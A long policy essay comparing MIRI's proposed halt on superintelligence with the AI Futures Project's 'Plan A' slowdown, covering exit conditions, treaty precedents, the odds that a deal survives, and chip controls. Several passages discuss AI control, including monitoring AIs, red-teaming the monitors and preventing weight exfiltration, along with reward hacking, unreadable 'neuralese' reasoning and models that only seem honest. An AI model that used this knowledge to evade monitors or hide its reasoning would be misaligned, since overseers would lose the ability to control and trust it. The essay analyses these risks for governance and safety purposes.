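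MIRI's own record in those years supports that judgement. But a halt today would involve many more researchers than before 2020, and they would have today's models to study. The essay therefore gives better evidence that theory without experiments went badly than that research during a halt would go badly.

*Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* raises a more specific problem, that a ban on publishing AI research could also restrict safety research, because the two overlap so much. This would interfere directly with one of the conditions for ending the halt, an established consensus that methods for giving a model good goals work. If officials banned the publication of a new method, only people with special clearance could check it. The Agreement needs a way for a wide range of scientists to examine dangerous results without making them public, and the draft doesn't provide one.

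MIRI's plan is also least detailed at this point. Scher and colleagues describe the final stage of the path to the Agreement, the safe creation of superintelligence, in a single sentence, in which the world "implements the solutions discovered above". Critics can fairly ask what those solutions would be.

### When a halt becomes a slowdown

In an exchange under the online announcement of the Agreement, one participant listed some arguments for a controlled slowdown that they found unpersuasive, including that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan. The participant answered that the treaty creates a governing body, which could easily make judgement calls "once people have started producing credible safety cases". Any more detailed plan "feels pretty fake to me", they wrote, because people in the future will know more.

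The response came from a "Thomas", almost certainly Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. Scher and colleagues thank Larsen for comments on an earlier version of the Agreement. Larsen asked whether a governing body that had begun to approve AI development wouldn't just be running Plan A. Larsen also complained that MIRI's treaty would substantially slow ordinary safety research instead of speeding it up, and thought it reasonable to summarise this as the lack of a good exit plan.

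The first participant did not see the resemblance as a problem, because MIRI wants somebody to build superintelligence eventually. In the participant's view, the two plans need much the same control over AI at first and differ mainly in what they do next. The participant also rejected the worry that a thirty-year pause would end in a sudden rush, arguing that governments with enough control to stop development could also restart it slowly.

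Larsen is right that the halt would become a controlled slowdown once the council started approving stronger models. If the council doubled the limit on training compute every year, for example, developers would need about nine years to get from 10²⁴ FLOP back to 5 × 10²⁶, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. The two plans would still differ, because they would begin with different evidence.

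Larsen would accept a safety case based on control, meaning an argument that developers could prevent a disaster even if the model tried to cause one, for example because other systems monitor everything it does. Researchers can test the safeguards on a particular model by telling it to attack them. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers could keep early human-level systems under control while getting useful work out of them, and think it would be hard to be confident of doing so. MIRI therefore wants much better evidence that a system has the right goals before anyone builds it.

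This makes Larsen's condition for ending the halt easier to verify, since officials can more easily judge whether a model can escape from a particular building than whether it has good goals. MIRI's higher standard would give more protection against a system clever enough to defeat the tests, but might never be met. The reply about safety cases is therefore incomplete. It identifies a body that could make the decision, but not what a credible safety case for ASI would contain, which MIRI and Larsen currently disagree about.

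### Two moratoria and how they fared

In the past, governments and scientists have had to decide whether to end a moratorium. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the organisms from spreading. Recombinant DNA combines genes from different organisms, and the biologists feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. They also called for an international conference to discuss what to do.

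The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to each experiment's estimated danger. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience accumulated.

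Asilomar is evidence that if the people who start a moratorium plan how to review it, it can end in an orderly way without proof that the work is safe. Researchers resumed work before they knew how dangerous the organisms were, because they thought they could contain them. That reasoning is much closer to Larsen's standard than to MIRI's.

The Asilomar precedent is a poor guide to the harder part of MIRI's plan. The pause lasted about seven months and covered a small community of scientists who were eager to get back to work. A laboratory accident would have been serious, but researchers could probably have learned from it and tightened the rules. Under MIRI's plan, someone would have to approve a step that might allow no second attempt.

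The moratorium on commercial whaling had a more definite exit clause. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review and, by 1990, to assess whale stocks and consider other limits, but the moratorium is still in force.

The commission's scientists developed a cautious procedure for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a population, and the commission accepted it in 1994. The ban remained mainly because members never agreed on how to supervise the hunt, and because many had come to oppose commercial whaling however healthy the stocks were. Lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes, so those opponents could block the change. Norway had formally objected to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed too.

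The whaling commission's history gives reason to doubt that a three-yearly review would end an AI halt. A review clause did not force the commission to act, even after its scientists had given it a usable method. People who first opposed whaling for one reason continued to oppose it for another, and supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence might do the same with the halt. Ending the halt would also be easier to block under the Agreement, because one founding power could block it alone, while blocking a change in the whaling commission takes more than a quarter of the votes.

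A halt on AI may not last as long as the whaling moratorium, however. Most countries gave up very little when they stopped hunting whales, but the United States and China would be giving up what they consider a source of wealth and military power, so they would have much more reason to lift the halt or leave it. The whaling moratorium also lasted because whales could recover in most of the world's oceans even while Norway and Japan kept hunting, whereas a halt on ASI fails if even one country builds it.

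## How long an agreement would hold

A halt has to last until researchers have finished the work that justifies it. Malo Bourgon expects an agreement to hold for perhaps 10 or 20 years, while a halt that waited for enhanced humans would take more than 30. It could fail earlier in at least five ways:

- The United States or China withdraws openly.
- A member government runs a secret project.
- A country outside the agreement builds ASI.
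- The members stay in but stop enforcing the rules.
- Better algorithms let people build ASI with less computing power than inspectors can track.

One failure can easily cause another. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a project has a good reason to withdraw from the agreement, and if nobody enforces the agreement, every government has a reason to cheat.

### What forecasters expect

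In July 2026 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimated a roughly 35–40% risk, with wide error bars, that an international deal to slow or pause AI would dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. Each outcome made up about half of that risk. Lifland guessed that a full halt would be more likely than Plan A to dissolve or weaken, because stronger AI could help governments develop technology that stabilises a deal, but wasn't confident about this.

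If the risk in each five-year period is *p*, and stays the same, the share of deals still intact after *n* periods is

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

With *p* between 0.35 and 0.40, half of such deals would have declined after seven or eight years. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting 31 years, the risk of it ending could be no more than about 2.2% a year. Lifland's estimate works out at 8–10% a year.

The AI Futures Project seems to expect the risk to fall over time. It puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A constant rate would give 58–64%. Combined with Lifland's figure, the 48% estimate implies that a deal that survived its first five years would have only a 13–20% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired in the next five. The table's last column assumes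 that the risk then stays at that lower level.

| Years | Deals intact, constant risk | Deals intact, risk falls after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60–65% | 60–65% |
| 10 | 36–42% | 52% |
| 20 | 13–18% | 33–39% |
| 30 | 5–8% | 21–29% |

The estimates in the two columns differ a lot, and both start from one forecaster's guess about a kind of deal nobody has ever made. Even in the more optimistic column, a halt has less than a one-in-three chance of lasting 30 years.

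Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, says that regimes of this sort often break down in the war games it runs. One participant described two sessions. In the first, an alarmed and competent American administration led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the alarmed and competent power, but it had nothing to offer an unwilling United States and couldn't persuade even Brazil, and the AIs won. These games are weak evidence about how long a deal would last. The second session started about nine months before superintelligence, so it mainly tested whether China could get a deal at all.

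### Why the risk might fall or rise

Governments might get used to a halt. After ten years, both countries would have agencies whose staff depended on it, and companies would have built their businesses around the permitted models. Inspectors would probably improve too. Plan A expresses the hope that reliable lie detectors will eventually make secret projects very hard to hide, and the Agreement would allow specialised AI of that kind.

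The average risk would also fall over time because fragile deals tend to decline first. Suppose half of all possible deals are fragile, with a 60% chance of declining in each five-year period, and half are sturdy, with a 15% chance. The average risk is 37.5% in the first period but only about 29% in the second, because more of the fragile deals have already declined. A halt that has survived for five years is therefore probably one of the sturdier ones, even if nothing about it has improved.

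Changes of leadership could raise the risk of collapse. A twenty-year halt would span five American presidential elections, and a later president might not remember the alarm that led to it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly. He notes that the START nuclear treaties held for decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

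The United States left the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so better inspection would not have saved it. Friedman argues more generally that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but can't give a state a reason to keep its own promises as technology, leaders and relative power change.

Disputes over unclear rules could also weaken a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure to settle them. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, American regulators want to ban the technique, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they agree. The essay adds that Beijing might refuse to sign because a senile or unstable American president could set off the destruction of both countries' data centres. MIRI's Agreement is less exposed to disputes over rules because the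 old rule stays if the two powers can't agree to relax it, though that would only help while both accepted the result.

### Hidden projects

Breakout time is how long a country would need to build an ASI after deciding to break the agreement. The longer it is, the more time others have to notice and respond.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that if one of them hid the other 1.5%, the hidden project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A reader asked why the hidden project would need over ten years when racing companies would finish the same work in about one. The reply was that progress depends heavily on computing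 power, and the hidden project has very little.

That estimate can't be applied directly to MIRI's halt. Plan A would make frontier research public, so a hidden team could use other people's discoveries, whereas under MIRI's ban it would have to make most of them itself. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) counts this as an extra safeguard, since a cheat would have to hide the research as well as the training run. But the hidden team could use existing models to do research. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the world is close to it when the slowdown begins. If a halt began earlier, a hidden team would have further to go.

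### When training gets cheaper

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the Agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off ASI "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Alexander worries that once university hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no government can be sure that its rivals aren't hiding a few machines.

How soon this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve during a halt. Steven Byrnes thinks the path to AGI runs through researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results. Once they have found the right approach, he expects tens of thousands of actors to be able to train an ASI from scratch. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A took nearly the opposite view, that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. In that case a halt would also stop most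 of the progress in algorithms. If the usual gain is threefold a year, the remaining tenth of it would be

3^0.1 ≈ 1.12,

or about 12% a year.

The largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need about 1,000 years to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025. The table shows how that time would shrink if better methods became widely known. The middle and bottom rows correspond to a tenfold and a hundredfold gain per decade.

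| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 330 years | 110 years | 37 years |
| 26% | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 58% | 10 years | 5 weeks | 9 hours |

At the recent threefold rate, the time needed to match a 2025 model would fall to about a year in just over six years. Matching such a model is not the same as building an ASI, but a 30-year halt still seems feasible only if the research ban works very well or most progress really does depend on large computers. A ten-year halt could hold despite much more leakage.

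### Taking the chip industry apart

MIRI decided against a treaty that would destroy chips and close factories, but some readers of Plan A want something close to it. One proposed that China and America's allies destroy a large share of their AI chips, the most advanced factories, the lithography machines that print the chips, and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that much of the practical knowledge would disappear. Another would end production of advanced lithography machines, shut down the existing ones, and let the remaining chips wear out. This would return new computer hardware to roughly the level of 2005.

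Governments could then watch for new factories, which are much easier to find than new algorithms. Suppose that intelligence agencies have a 20% chance each year of noticing an attempt to break out. An attempt that takes two years goes unnoticed with probability

0.8² = 64%,

but one that takes ten years does so with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought that dismantling the chip supply might be at least as good as Plan A, but he worried about chips that had already been hidden. A secret project with 100,000 of them would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would be using far more, but it might gain a lot if the chip supply had been dismantled. He imagined that by 2040, talks on restarting AI development had stalled, while the secret project had made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The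 project would then be a few years from automating AI research, and perhaps a few more from ASI. He didn't think it was obvious how this would turn out.

Hidden chips would wear out, but that might not help much. If 10% failed every year while efficiency rose by 26%, the low end of Kokotajlo's range, the project's effective computing power would still grow by

0.9 × 1.26 ≈ 1.13,

or 13% a year. Dismantling would therefore protect well against a country that started from nothing, and less well against one that had kept a secret stock. It would also cost far more than MIRI's version, since ordinary computers and phones depend on many of the same factories.

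Dismantling would also help if the deal fails. Kokotajlo has warned in an interview that after a slowdown collapses, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. MIRI's Agreement carries the same risk, because it would track new chips but wouldn't stop companies from making them. A failed halt would still have delayed ASI, and Lifland thinks that even one that dissolved after three years would leave the world better off than an unbroken race. But the resumed race could move faster, leaving less time to react.

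### Countries outside the agreement

In an article about countries that refuse to join, MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage can't fully remove the danger. An outside country could try to build an ASI or host research that member states had banned. It could attract some of the few people able to advance frontier AI, and its companies could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance. Monitoring it would cost money, which might discourage smaller countries from joining.

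MIRI's main answer to countries outside the agreement is to control chips. The United States, China and their close allies make nearly all advanced chips, and an outsider's existing stock would gradually break down or become obsolete. Members would get access to shared computing clusters, and poorer members would get help with the cost of inspection. Members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services, and any outsider that moved toward ASI would face the same escalating penalties as a member. MIRI would also fund jobs in safer research for former AI developers, so a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them. Developers who did forbidden work abroad would risk arrest.

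This would probably be enough for most countries, as long as the two leading powers stayed committed. MIRI admits that progress on algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. Its historical examples, again North Korea and Iran, are less reassuring. Sabotage is also much riskier against an outsider that already has nuclear weapons.

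### Allies against a common threat

MIRI prefers to compare its proposed halt to a military coalition of rivals who face a greater danger. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Hitler, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. MIRI finds nonproliferation a less apt comparison because it keeps a weapon from spreading, while a halt would keep even superpowers from developing one. MIRI imagines a case in which either Washington or Beijing becomes fairly confident that ASI would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

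The comparison explains why enemies might join, but MIRI's examples were short-lived. It lists seven coalitions, from the Greek alliance against Persia in 481 BC to the campaign against ISIS. By its dates, the longest lasted ten years and three lasted only two. MIRI says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and this threat would remain until somebody solved alignment. But governments respond to the threat they perceive. Hitler's armies were visible every day, whereas a successful halt would prevent new systems like those that had alarmed people into accepting it. A government that had never been fully convinced of the danger might well lose interest first.

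### Treaties that have lasted for decades

Some arms-control agreements have lasted much longer than wartime coalitions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, though several members have broken it. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and outsiders learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. In response to Iraq, the treaty's inspection agency adopted stronger rules in 1997 that let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the rules, which is some evidence that verification can improve over time.

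The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has a worse record. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's real scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. The convention is still in force, but by Lifland's definition it was arguably in decline from the start.

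Large AI projects should be harder to hide than biological weapons work. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw at least 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the Agreement would have inspectors. But a single successful violation could defeat the halt completely, whereas a treaty on nuclear or biological weapons can still do a lot of good after someone breaks it. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, compared with five that had tested them by 1968. If ASI spread in a similar way, the result would be a disaster if MIRI is right about alignment.

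The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is probably the closest precedent, because two rival superpowers agreed to give up a technology that might have given one a decisive advantage. The treaty took effect in 1972 and strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the rules. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989, and the treaty survived. The United States left in 2002, after six months' notice, because President George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences.

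That treaty lasted almost 30 years, far longer than Lifland's estimate implies for a typical AI deal. It survived a serious violation by one of its two members, partly because the violation was a huge building that satellites could see. But missile defence worked badly in those years, so neither side lost much by forgoing it. Advanced AI is already valuable, and each government would know that the other could gain a great deal by leaving.

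## The rival proposal to keep building slowly under an agreement

The AI Futures Project based Plan A on the idea that if an international deal may last only a few years, researchers should get as much out of each year as they can. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, companies keep building stronger models under supervision, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and its subtitle calls it the least bad plan the group knows of.

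The Plan A team shares much of MIRI's worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people if the present race continued. Soares called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen, in a response included in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone should build stronger AI before researchers know how to align it.

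### From a deal to superintelligence in ten years

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner makes a deal with China the next year. Each country declares its AI chips and moves them to licensed data centres that the other can inspect, and auditors track new chips from the factory. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. The first batch might cost a few billion dollars, and later equipment would add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

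Up to this point Plan A resembles MIRI's Agreement. But MIRI would ban research that makes general AI more capable, while Plan A would require companies to publish it. They would post their model designs, their training methods and a running log of activity in their research data centres. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then look for unsafe shortcuts and hidden biases. Companies that had fallen behind could also catch up, so no single firm or government would end up with the only powerful AI. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main way countries would decide what the rules should be.

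The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable any model could be and raise it together. After an initial stop of about a year, companies would develop models as capable as top human experts by roughly the fifth year. The governments would then hold the ceiling there until they had very high confidence in alignment, which takes about five more years in the scenario.

Companies would need a safety case at each step, and the early ones would rely mostly on control. Several AIs from different companies would monitor everything a model did. Other AIs would try to get past the monitors, and engineers would fix the holes they found. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the limit on AI capabilities would stay at the human level.

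With these safeguards in place, researchers would try to make the AIs honest, which Kokotajlo says takes work that racing companies neglect. For example, some of the programming tasks they use in training probably have no proper solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating, and nobody has made it a priority to remove them all. Companies could also stick to models that reason in readable English. Models that carried their reasoning forward in complicated internal signals, which researchers call neuralese, might be five times more efficient, but people couldn't read their plans. Kokotajlo thinks that with a couple of years of such work and a huge investment, researchers could have expert-level AIs that really are honest in every situation anyone has tested. He would then have perhaps a billion of them, thinking at 100 times human speed, look for a kind of AI whose good behaviour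 people could prove. If they found nothing, governments could keep extending the pause.

Life would change quickly even during the pause. The economy would roughly double every year. By 2036 only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and everyone would receive a dividend from the proceeds of AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expected this to be "very bewildering and scary". The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15%.

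In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, recorded in August 2026, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation would be easier to get first and would make the deal more likely.

### Why the authors rank a shutdown second

The president in the scenario chooses among five plans. Plan D is to keep racing. Plan C is also a race, but the United States gives up some of its lead to do safety work. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. Plan A is the deal, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development.

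Plan S is the closest of the five plans to MIRI's proposal, though its halt might be much shorter. The version Eli Lifland finds most attractive starts with a halt of at least three to five years, then proceeds to expert-level AI and on to superintelligence much more slowly than Plan A. Lifland ranks it well above Plans B, C and D. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors conceded that it might be better than Plan A.

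They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to be fragile. A new president could abandon a halt that had produced little, whereas Plan A would make steady progress toward the point where the world no longer needed the deal. They also worry that under a halt, a hidden project would eventually pull ahead of everyone else. Under Plan A, governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to stay in front, though these projects would still have to go fairly slowly because the hidden project would be stealing much of their work. Finally, a halt would give up the wealth that expert-level AI could create.

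The authors also see advantages in a shutdown. It is simpler to run, so officials have fewer chances to make a fatal mistake, and it avoids the social upheaval. Kokotajlo thinks it might be the only plan that concentrates power less than his own. If agreements hardly ever broke down, Lifland would rate the two plans about equally, with Plan S possibly ahead. Lifland would still want to build superintelligence, probably within 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and hidden projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

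Plan S leaves out human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider the most promising use of a long halt. When a reader asked why, Kokotajlo answered that enhanced people might race to ASI faster. He noted that many of the people racing today, at Anthropic and OpenAI, already have very high IQs.

### What stronger AI would add to each year

Given Lifland's 35–40% risk of decline within five years, the progress made before an early collapse matters a good deal. A halt that collapsed after three years would have allowed three years of research by humans on old models. Lifland argues that under Plan A, researchers would by then also have had help from better AIs and have studied systems closer to the ones that could take over. Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years would be enough if only humans did the research.

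This answers one of MIRI's points well. MIRI seems to think alignment needs a long chain of ideas, each depending on the one before, so that extra researchers don't help much. AIs that thought 100 times faster than people could get through 20 years of such thinking in about ten weeks, if they could do it at all and didn't have to wait for experiments or human reviewers.

The cost is that a stronger model might cause a disaster while the deal was still working. Call the chance of that *c*. Suppose the deal then fails and the race resumes. Let *a* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe after a failed halt, and *b* the chance that it does after a failed Plan A. Plan A is safer if

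*c* + (1 − *c*)*b* < *a*,

or *c* < (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

If help from AIs cut the later risk from 50% to 40%, it would be worth accepting up to a 17% chance that Plan A itself caused a disaster. A pessimist who thought the help would cut the risk from 95% to 94% should accept the same 17%, because the chance of avoiding disaster after a failed halt would be only 5% anyway. Pessimism about alignment is therefore not enough to reject Plan A unless the critic also believes that the AIs' help would be worth almost nothing. However, this comparison covers only deals that fail, and the longer a deal is likely to hold, the less reason there is to take the extra risk.

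### Why Soares expects the wrong answers

Soares thinks AI help with alignment would be worth very little. He expects people who work with AIs on it to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest conclusion would be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would probably keep going rather than accept this.

Kokotajlo says the MIRI staff he has talked to expect Plan A to go wrong even earlier. They think officials would approve AIs that only seemed honest, so the trustworthy workforce would never exist. Better control and interpretability could reduce this danger, though they would be less useful if the AIs were honest but shared their human colleagues' mistakes.

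In one of the AI Futures Project's war games, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players in charge of the companies told the AIs to go faster. The players invented these events, and the game simulated a race rather than Plan A. But it suggests that people who know the subject find Soares's prediction plausible.

Soares still sees some hope in Plan A. If humanity were especially competent and lucky, leaders might heed the warning signs and switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". Inspectors would already be watching the chips, and if the warnings came during the pause at expert level, leaders might only have to keep the existing ceiling. The switch would be much harder if the expert-level AIs were themselves the danger. By then most Americans would live on money those AIs generated, and few governments would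 want to shut them down over disputed evidence.

### Problems that nobody can score

AI labour should help most where somebody can score the results. In Plan A's control work, for example, researchers can test whether an attacking AI gets past the monitors, so a large AI workforce could try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. But MIRI is worried about failures that nobody can score. If researchers could measure whether a system would turn on people once it was able to win, they would have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Kokotajlo accepts that such hidden failures are a central difficulty, and they are one reason he wants years rather than months.

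Poor judgement would also limit what a huge workforce could achieve. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is sound, and a reviewer is right about 80% of proposals, whether they are sound or not. Of the proposals the reviewer approves, the share that are sound is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 4%.

A billion AI researchers would produce many more sound proposals, but 96% of the proposals that passed review would still be wrong. Further reviews would help a lot if the reviewers made independent mistakes, but copies of the same model would often make the same mistakes.

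One critic of Plan A wrote online that alignment research is not held back by a lack of the things AIs are good at now or are on track to become good at. That is one person's experience, and Plan A relies on AIs much better than today's. But those AIs, or the people directing them, would have to judge research well in addition to producing it quickly.

### Whether Plan A has a better way out

Plan A has a more definite ending than MIRI's Agreement, which has no end date and which both founding powers would have to amend before anyone could build an ASI. But Plan A's date of 2040 is less important than it looks. In the scenario, governments in 2040 give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, so that a reckless leader can't cause a catastrophe. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterward, but Alexander writes that this timing is "just for narrative flow"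 and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs ask for that long. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that Plan A's authors seem careful not to call the handover wise.

What Plan A mainly offers is a procedure, and the procedure depends on regulators who can tell a good safety case from a bad one. Kokotajlo calls the danger that they will approve something unsafe "literally our number one concern". If reaching ASI took ten approvals, and all of his 15% risk came from mistakes in them, each approval would have to be safe

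0.85^(1/10) ≈ 98.4%

of the time. Few regulators of a new technology could promise that.

A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined how this might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about data that makes its chatbot smoother to use. Academics tell an American agency that the model also seems smarter. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because an underwater data centre was harming fish, and it is busy with complaints about other companies' AI. By the time it finds signs that the technique encourages scheming, European and American companies have already copied it. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way, but trusted them to control chips and factories, which are physical.

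Kokotajlo answers that regulators would at least be well informed, because scientists could read every company's safety case and rival companies would have a motive to attack it. He also says that anyone very afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer Plan S. That is fair, but a halt only postpones the approvals. Whoever ends MIRI's halt would have to make similar decisions, with more years of theory but less experience of strong models.

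Plan A's exit seems more credible up to the level of human experts, because people can test safeguards against a system whose work they still mostly understand. For the step from there to ASI, Plan A offers no better test than MIRI does, only the hope that the AIs will invent one.

The blogger 1a3orn, who wrote *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that governments would have no agreed way to settle disputes over safety cases, such as the two presidents' quarrel over AI that learns on the job. In the scenario, practices become illegal if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think them unsafe, but 1a3orn says countries usually sign agreements to avoid that sort of bargaining. Nuclear deterrence also works partly because radar can detect an incoming missile, whereas only a panel of quarrelling experts could say that an intelligence explosion had begun. Kokotajlo replied that the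 authors had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loose deal would be a big improvement on the present. The last point is probably right if the two countries sign. 1a3orn worries that they won't, because each would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing the rules.

The same essay objects to Plan A's surveillance. Under the plan, the world could use at most 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that promise not to record what customers ask, a millionth of the 100 billion allowed for services that make no such promise. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work if the private services had a much larger share.

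### Chips or algorithms

Plan A would hold back algorithms while companies went on building data centres. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. He calculates from the scenario's figures that the world's AI computing power would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so *C* times as much computing power would speed it up by a factor of

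5^(log₁₀ *C*).

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would run 25 times as fast in 2033, taking about two weeks, and 625 times as fast in 2040, taking about 14 hours. A country that broke the agreement could also start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned.

The proposed remedy is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. Chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending a code, and the United States might build its data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less risk of a world war. Davidson argues that this wouldn't be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could quickly rebuild. The rival would have to destroy those too, and by then they would make up most of the economy. Kokotajlo admits that leaders might be afraid to act. He thinks they would hold back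 only if they judged the danger to be fairly small, and that the world would still be better off than it is now.

The timing counts against Lifland's argument. After three years, Plan A would have produced about two years of cautious building, and AIs at the level of top experts would still be about two years away, but the stock of chips would be 100 times larger. If the deal failed then and nobody destroyed the chips, the world would face most of the extra danger with only a small part of the extra research done.

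Davidson would therefore start instead by banning new data centres and chip factories, while letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to get rid of chips they already had. An employee of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and helped produce the scenario, favours a similar policy called Plan A* and thinks it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the authors counts Plan A* among about five plans that can compete with their own.

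Whether limiting chips would gain that much time depends on how far better algorithms need bigger computers. On Davidson's figures, the stock of chips grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. If algorithms add a factor of three, effective computing power grows 15-fold. Without new chips it would grow only threefold, and a year's worth of progress would take

log 15 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

If only a tenth of algorithmic progress could continue without more chips, effective computing power would grow by about 12% a year, and the same progress would take

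log 15 ÷ log 1.12 ≈ 24 years.

If ASI were a year away when the limits began, a delay of 15 to 30 years would require something close to the second assumption.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a plan of this kind, but he still prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new types of AI are more likely to break safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. And the safest way to build a model might need ten times as much computing power, which would be available in a world with plenty of chips. MIRI would further object that better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Limiting chips alone may be a reasonable way to gain a decade or two, but it would not support the open-ended halt that MIRI wants.

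MIRI's plan would also leave some tinder, but presumably far less than Plan A would, since companies would have no new frontier models to train and less reason to buy hardware.

| | MIRI's Agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What is allowed | Existing models, specialised AI, and small or medium-sized training runs | Stronger general models up to a shared, rising ceiling, with open research and many more chips |
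| Who decides | The United States and China, unanimously, with the CTB running the system day to day | Each country's own regulator, with governments bargaining over disputes |
| What ends the restriction | Both powers amend the Agreement, ideally after experts agree that alignment methods would work on an ASI; no date | Regulators accept a safety case for ASI, around 2040 in the scenario or later if alignment remains unsolved |
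| What happens if the deal fails in year 3 | The race resumes from the old models, with three years of mostly human research and somewhat more chips | The race resumes from better models, with some AI-assisted research and about 100 times the chips, unless the two countries destroy the new ones |
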